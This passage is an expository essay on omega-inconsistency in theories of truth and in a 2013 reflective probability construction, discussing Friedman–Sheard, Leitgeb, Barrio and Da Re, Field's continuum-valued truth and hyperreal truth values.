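| Standard numbers | Excluded by what has probability 1 | Yes | In the model, but excluded by what has probability 1 | Yes | Yes, if the starting theory is true of them |
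| Computability | At best a limit of computable guesses | Not even a limit of computable guesses | Not even a limit of computable guesses | At best a limit of computable guesses | Computable each day |
| Self-reflection | Correct to within any positive fraction | Exact, if stated with a truth predicate | Fails for some sentences | Correct about programs that halt, with either answer allowed at a tie | Errors about each day's prices shrink to 0, but the limit fails |

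## How serious a defect is omega-inconsistency?

Philosophers of truth have argued about how serious omega-inconsistency is since the 1980s, because Friedman and Sheard's theory, FS, is omega-inconsistent. FS is consistent and proves no false arithmetic, so some logicians accept it. Others think that a theory with only nonstandard models cannot be a theory of truth. Most of their arguments also apply to the 2013 construction, but some are weaker there, because giving a sentence probability 1 is a different commitment from asserting it as a theorem.

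### Losing the intended interpretation

In *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, Leitgeb (2007) lists eight things we would want from a theory of truth, including that it allow the standard interpretation. He argues that it makes little sense to call a sentence true before settling what it is about. When an arithmetician claims that x + y = y + x for all x and y, she is talking about all and only the natural numbers. An omega-inconsistent theory rules out that reading, even if the theory is consistent. A truth theory also needs the standard numbers because it uses numerical codes to refer to sentences, which are finite strings of signs. If all its models must contain extra numbers, the theory is no longer only about finite strings.

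An earlier paper of his, *Theories of truth which have no standard models*, added a new theorem to McGee's. The new theorem replaces McGee's consistency principle with the rule that derives φ from a proof that φ is true, and the axiom "if it is true that φ is true, then φ is true". So more than one set of natural-looking principles excludes the standard model.

Barrio (2011), in *Teorías de la verdad sin modelos estándar*, applies the complaint to FS. He has no objection to PA's nonstandard models, because PA also has the standard one, but adding the axioms of FS leaves only nonstandard models. The purpose of a truth predicate was to let us call arithmetical sentences true of the natural numbers, and he doubts that the predicate of FS can do this. Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, add that in every model of FS the truth predicate applies to some object that codes no sentence.

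The symbol P has the same problem, at least if the starting axioms include induction for formulas that contain P. P assigns a value above 0.99 to every conjunction "0 = 0 and 0 = 0 and ..." with an ordinary number of copies of "0 = 0". Under induction, no formula can separate the ordinary numbers from the extra ones, so P also assigns a value above 0.99 to some conjunction of nonstandard length, which nobody could write down.

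This does no harm as long as we ask only about particular sentences. P is a function, so it must have some value at every number, and its value at such a code implies nothing about its value at a real sentence. Generalisations cause trouble because a claim about "every sentence with probability above 0.99" also covers this endless conjunction, which we never meant to include. An agent needs such general claims to trust its successors, so the objection is more serious for that use of P than for looking up single probabilities.

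"Some number" also loses its intended sense. The sentence H is equivalent to "for some natural number n, P('H') < 1 − 1/(n+1)". H has probability 1, but it is false if P names ℙ and the numbers are the ordinary ones. Anyone who accepts every sentence of probability 1 must therefore let "number" cover more than 0, 1, 2 and so on, or let P stand for something other than ℙ.

Arithmetical soundness does not answer this objection. Barrio and Da Re point out that we can add every truth of arithmetic to FS without contradiction, but their complaint still applies, because even a theorem such as "0 is not the successor of any number" then belongs to a theory that we cannot read as being about the natural numbers alone. Using two readings, with standard numbers for sentences without P and nonstandard ones for the rest, would make "number" change its meaning partway through proofs about P, because those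 proofs use arithmetic. This problem would arise even if the construction starts from true arithmetic, which ensures that no false sentence of pure arithmetic comes out true.

Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten have defended FS by comparing it with set theory. They argue that we accept set theory although we cannot prove that it has a well-behaved model, or any model at all. Barrio replies that being unable to prove that a model exists is very different from being able to prove that it does not. His reply applies equally to ℙ, because we can prove that the probability-one theory has no standard model and can identify the sentence responsible.

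A defender of the 2013 construction can accept PA and the reflection axioms, which the intended interpretation satisfies, and treat H as a mistake. A defender of FS lacks this option, because anyone who asserts FS has to assert all its theorems, including the ones that exclude the standard model. But a reasoner whose beliefs are given by ℙ cannot separate H from the reflection axioms by looking at its probabilities, since they all have probability 1. We can separate them only because we can describe ℙ from outside.

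### Inferring a generalisation from its instances

Adding the omega rule, which infers a generalisation from all its instances, makes the probability-one theory inconsistent. A defender can answer that no finite proof can use the rule, so the contradiction will never arise in practice.

Barrio states a version of the objection without mentioning infinite proofs. In second-order arithmetic with its full semantics, variables can range over all sets of numbers. Richard Dedekind proved that every model of this theory is a copy of the standard one. Adding the axioms of FS produces a theory with no model, even though no proof in it leads to a contradiction.

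The 2013 construction has a similar limit. ℙ comes from a measure over complete consistent theories, where "consistent" means only that no finite proof yields a contradiction. ℙ could not come from a countably additive measure over models of full second-order arithmetic, because those models contain only the standard numbers, so the Gaifman condition would hold. The existence theorem therefore depends on a notion of consistency that permits nonstandard numbers.

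Barrio thinks it is hard to justify refusing to consider second-order logic, because mathematicians accept inferences that no first-order theory can reproduce, and because Dedekind's theorem is a reason to think that the second-order axioms express what we mean by "number". His argument is convincing if the probability-one theory is supposed to describe the numbers. It is weaker if the theory only describes what an idealised reasoner believes, since full second-order logic has no complete system of finite proofs for the reasoner to use. But even then, the reasoner is certain of something that we can see is false.

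Barrio's own remedy is to accept theories weaker than FS, but not FS itself. He divides FS into a sequence FS₀, FS₁, FS₂ and so on, each allowing more uses of the closure rule (the step from a proof of φ to "φ is true") than the last. Each theory in the sequence has a standard model, but their union, FS, does not. He would accept each theory and always be ready to move to the next.

Something similar is possible for ℙ, if it starts from a theory like the one in *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*. Any finite number of probability-one sentences then have a model with the ordinary numbers. But P in that model has to differ from ℙ by an ordinary fraction, as it did when a value of 0.9995 for P('H') satisfied H and the first thousand denials. Taking more denials brings P closer to ℙ, but no single interpretation of P over the ordinary numbers satisfies H and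 all the denials.

### What consistency and soundness leave intact

Several logicians think omega-inconsistency is tolerable. Barrio and Da Re quote Michael Sheard, who wrote in 2001 that it is no "significant impediment" to using a theory effectively. They also quote Horsten, who hoped that FS's arithmetical soundness could remove the appearance that the theory is unsound. Halbach and Horsten argued that the bad effects are confined to self-referential sentences about truth, where our intuitions are of little use.

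Christiano and his colleagues were similarly relaxed about the errors in their construction. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one reader found the one-way reflection principle disappointing. A co-author replied that he could see why a mathematician would want both directions, but that in practice he was nearly as happy to "eat the epsilon of error".

There are good reasons for this attitude. For any sentence φ and any rational number a other than ℙ(φ), the reflection principle assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') < a if ℙ(φ) < a, and probability 0 if ℙ(φ) > a. So for each φ, the assignment can get this comparison wrong for at most one rational a, namely ℙ(φ) itself. A user who avoids that comparison will never notice an error of this kind.

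The defence covers the endpoint sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1, because ℙ(G) is exactly 1. It does not cover H, because ℙ(H) is also 1 and none of the thresholds in H equals 1. The assignment therefore gets every individual comparison in H right, and is wrong only about whether at least one of them holds. So even a reasoner that never needs an exact comparison can be wrong about H. The agents who keep leaving the button to somebody else make the same mistake, and as a result they fail completely to achieve their goal.

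The damage also extends beyond odd self-referential sentences. Barrio and Da Re observe that FS refutes "every theorem of FS is true", a general statement that does not refer to itself and that anybody who accepts FS would want to accept. The proof uses McGee's sentence γ, a theorem of FS which denies that the claims C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on all hold. FS can also prove that each of these claims is a theorem of FS. If all theorems of FS were true, all the claims would hold, which contradicts γ. So FS proves that some of its theorems are not true.

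For ℙ, the corresponding general statement is inner reflection, which has probability 0 if the axioms include the claim that P is coherent and gives PA probability 1. This is again a natural statement, since it expresses the property that the construction was meant to have. The argument uses the endpoint sentence, which is strange, but its conclusion concerns a principle that people have good reason to care about.

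Stephen Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences each claiming that all the later ones are untrue, is a useful comparison. In *Yablo's paradox and ω-inconsistency* (2005), Jeffrey Ketland argues that the list is only "ω-paradoxical". If we assume separately for each sentence that it is true exactly when all the later ones are untrue, the resulting theory is omega-inconsistent but still consistent. Deriving a contradiction requires a single principle that covers the whole list. Similarly, we can consistently have all the particular reflection axioms for ℙ, but a problem arises when we want one sentence that covers them all.

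Yatabe has defended omega-inconsistent truth theories on different grounds, linking them to co-induction, a method computer scientists use to define endless objects, such as a stream of data with no last item. He argues that if we reject these theories, we also reject a useful method. Barrio and Da Re answer with a sentence equivalent to "I am true, it is true that I am true, and so on for ever". It has the endless structure that Yatabe describes, but we can add it to PA and keep the standard numbers, so the method does not require omega-inconsistency.

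Leitgeb treats the standard interpretation as one of several desirable properties that we cannot have together. If we want classical logic and a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, we can have any two of these properties but not all three: the standard interpretation, truth that follows the structure of sentences, and the same logic inside and outside the truth predicate. FS gives up the first, and Kripke's theory in its best-known form gives up the third.

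Leitgeb also asks whether we should consider how badly a theory fails a requirement. In the 2013 construction, P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at most an infinitesimal, but the Gaifman condition fails for H by the largest possible amount.

### Field and continuum-valued truth

Hartry Field faced a choice of this kind in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). The theory in question uses a logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz, in which truth values are real numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If A has value a and B has value b, then

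- "not A" has value 1 − a;
- "if A, then B" has value 1 if a is at most b, and 1 − a + b otherwise;
- the strong conjunction of A and B has value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative;
- "every n has F" has the greatest value that is no higher than any of its instances.

"A is true" always has the same value as A. The value v of the liar sentence must satisfy v = 1 − v, so it is 1/2. Each operation is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any finite collection of self-referential sentences without quantifiers also has a consistent assignment of values.

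*Infinitesimally False* quotes Field as rating this theory highly because one can always replace "A is true" with A and because its "if" behaves reasonably. But he wanted a version with "every" and "some" that was free of inconsistency, omega-inconsistency and anything "similarly unpleasant".

Greg Restall had already shown that this was impossible. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995), he proves that Peano arithmetic in this logic is just classical Peano arithmetic, and that adding the truth predicate gives an omega-inconsistent theory. His proof uses a sentence R equivalent to "for some k, Rₖ is not true", where Rₖ is the strong conjunction of k copies of R.

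Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, records how a logic group at the University of Connecticut worked through the construction. One starts with a formula that describes some list of sentences. A computable function turns it into a new list, whose first sentence denies that all the later sentences on the old list are true. Each later sentence on the new list is the strong conjunction of the first sentence with the one before it. Diagonalisation then gives a formula for which the old list and the new one are the same. (In this version the later sentences start with two copies, which does not affect the argument.)

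Let v be the value of R. If v is 1, every Rₖ also has value 1, so "for some k, Rₖ is not true" has value 0, and R would have to have value 0. If v is 1 − ε for some positive ε, Rₖ has value 1 − kε until this reaches 0. It reaches 0 at some ordinary k, so R would have to have value 1. R therefore cannot have any real value if k ranges only over ordinary numbers. If k can also be nonstandard, R and every ordinary Rₖ can have value 1, because a nonstandard k can be the witness.

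R is closely related to H. The strong conjunction of k copies has value 0 exactly when v is at most 1 − 1/k, so R uses the thresholds 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, although it contains no fractions. In both cases the value cannot be below 1, but if it is 1, no ordinary number is a witness.

Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, explains the same result with a proof instead of an argument about models. He uses a strengthened form of Curry's paradox, which concerns a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1". In the version Barrio and Da Re adapt from him, a sentence D is equivalent to the claim that at least one of these sentences is true: "if D, then 0 = 1", "if D, then if D, then 0 = 1", and so on. If D has value 1 − ε, these sentences have values ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, up to 1, which leads to the same conflict as Restall's sentence.

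Bacon also finds two natural subsystems of Łukasiewicz's logic that each avoid omega-inconsistency, although combining them brings it back. This is encouraging for anyone who wants gradual truth values and is willing to weaken the logic. It is less helpful to supporters of the 2013 construction, because the derivation for H uses classical logic, elementary arithmetic and the reflection principle, and the construction was meant to preserve classical logic and arithmetic.

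Barrio and Da Re report that Field later required omega-consistency of his own theory, and that he too objected to nonstandard models because they interfere with syntax. His decision to give up the continuum-valued theory seems reasonable for a theory of truth, since we need a truth predicate largely to make general claims, such as "everything she said is true", and the theory breaks down when quantifiers are involved. The case is less clear for ℙ, because particular probabilities are useful even to someone who never generalises about them. But if the purpose of ℙ is self-trust, the case is much the same as Field's.

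### Truth values between the real numbers

*Infinitesimally False* proposes adding more truth values, which was also the remedy each time a new liar sentence caused a problem in a logic with finitely many values. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals and satisfy all the first-order laws of the real numbers.

The rule for "every" then needs to change. For the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the greatest real number that is no higher than any of them is 0. There is no greatest such number among the hyperreals, because if a positive infinitesimal δ is below all the values, so is the larger number 2δ. The essay avoids this problem by letting quantifiers range over a hyperfinite list, which has N members for some nonstandard number N. Such a list has a least value, just as a finite list does.

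We can now find the value of R. Suppose the longest conjunction has N copies, and let R have value 1 − ε. The least value on the list is that of the longest conjunction, 1 − Nε, so "for some k, Rₖ is not true" has value Nε. This must equal the value of R:

1 − ε = Nε, so ε = 1/(N + 1).

R therefore has value 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1. (If Nε were 1 or more, R would have value 1 and ε would be 0, which is impossible.) The same formula holds for ordinary N, so the value approaches 1 as N grows.

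| Copies in the longest conjunction | Value of R | Value of the longest conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| N, nonstandard | 1 − 1/(N + 1) | 1/(N + 1) |

With one copy, R is the ordinary liar. If N is nonstandard, Rₖ has a value infinitesimally below 1 for every standard k, and the values fall to nearly 0 only among the nonstandard conjunctions. "R is true" has exactly the same value as R, without the infinitesimal error found in the 2013 construction.

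The essay presents this as a proposal, without a consistency proof, and raises serious doubts about it. If quantifiers cover only N things, there may be only N numbers. Addition would then fail for sums greater than N, so the theory would no longer be Peano arithmetic. The result might also be an endless sequence of theories, each able to express truth only for smaller ones, which would recreate Tarski's hierarchy. The value of R, 1 − 1/(N + 1), gives some support to this worry, because if the numbers stop at N, then N + 1 is not one of them.

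The proposal does not restore the standard numbers either, since its quantifiers explicitly range over nonstandard ones as well. Someone who accepts it can no longer object that the theory fails to describe 0, 1, 2 and so on. But Barrio and Da Re's point about syntax still applies, because some of the "conjunctions" on the list are too long for anybody to write.

Allowing infinitesimals in the values of ℙ itself would help with the endpoint sentence G. If ℙ(G) were 1 − δ and P named ℙ exactly, G would be true and have a probability infinitesimally close to 1. But if ℙ(H) were 1 − δ, H would still be false over the standard numbers, just as it was when only P took infinitesimal values. Infinitesimal values therefore don't help with omega-inconsistency unless we also accept nonstandard numbers.

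### Exact thresholds in any ordered system

Adding values cannot make exact self-knowledge possible, however many we add. Let the values come from any collection in which, of any two different values, one is lower. Let 0 be the lowest value and 1 the highest. Take a value p above 0 that the language can name, where p may be 1 itself. Exact reflection at p means that for every sentence φ:

- if the value of φ is below p, then "P('φ') < p" has value 1;
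- if the value of φ is p or higher, then "P('φ') < p" has value 0.

Let G be equivalent to P('G') < p, and assume that equivalent sentences have the same value. Then G cannot consistently have any value. If its value is below p, the first condition makes it 1, which is not below p. If its value is p or higher, the second condition makes it 0, which is below p.

The argument uses only the order of the values, so it works equally well for fractions, real numbers and hyperreals, and p could be 1 minus an infinitesimal. For example, if the language could name an infinitesimal δ, and we made ℙ certain of each P('φ') to within δ, the threshold sentences would require errors even smaller than δ.

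This settles a question from the 2013 discussion. The reader who disliked the one-way principle worried about "leaving money on the table", and said the error would be satisfying if we knew nothing better was possible. He suggested using closed intervals, which include their endpoints. One author replied that they had tried this a fair amount without success.

Reflection for closed intervals fails even in one direction. Suppose that whenever a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, the statement a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b has probability 1, and let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. If ℙ(G) were at least 0.3, it would lie in [0.3, 1], so P('G') < 0.3 would have probability 0, and so would G. If ℙ(G) were below 0.3, it would lie in [0, c] for some c < 0.3, so G would have probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so some error at exact thresholds is unavoidable.

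The argument doesn't apply to the hyperreal proposal because its logic has no sentence whose value jumps from 1 to 0 at a threshold. A commenter on *Infinitesimally False* pointed out that "this sentence has truth value 0" would be paradoxical for hyperreal values too. According to the reply, the logic can handle only truth functions that change continuously, which is "a real compromise", though a smaller one than many other theories require.

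We can still come close to the forbidden sentence. Let Z be equivalent to the strong conjunction of k copies of "not Z". If Z has value z, the conjunction has value 1 − kz, or 0 if that is negative, so z = 1/(k + 1). For k = 1, Z is the liar sentence, with value 1/2. For k = 99, the conjunction has value 0 unless z is below about 0.01, so Z nearly amounts to "my value is 0", and its own value is 0.01. According to the reply, a committed supporter might deny that a truth value of exactly 0 really exists.

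That answer is not available for the 2013 construction, because its language contains yes-or-no comparisons such as P('G') < 0.3, and each is either true or false in every model. Keeping these sharp comparisons means giving up certainty about the right answer at the threshold. The hyperreal proposal instead gives up the sharp comparisons and preserves the exact link between A and "A is true".
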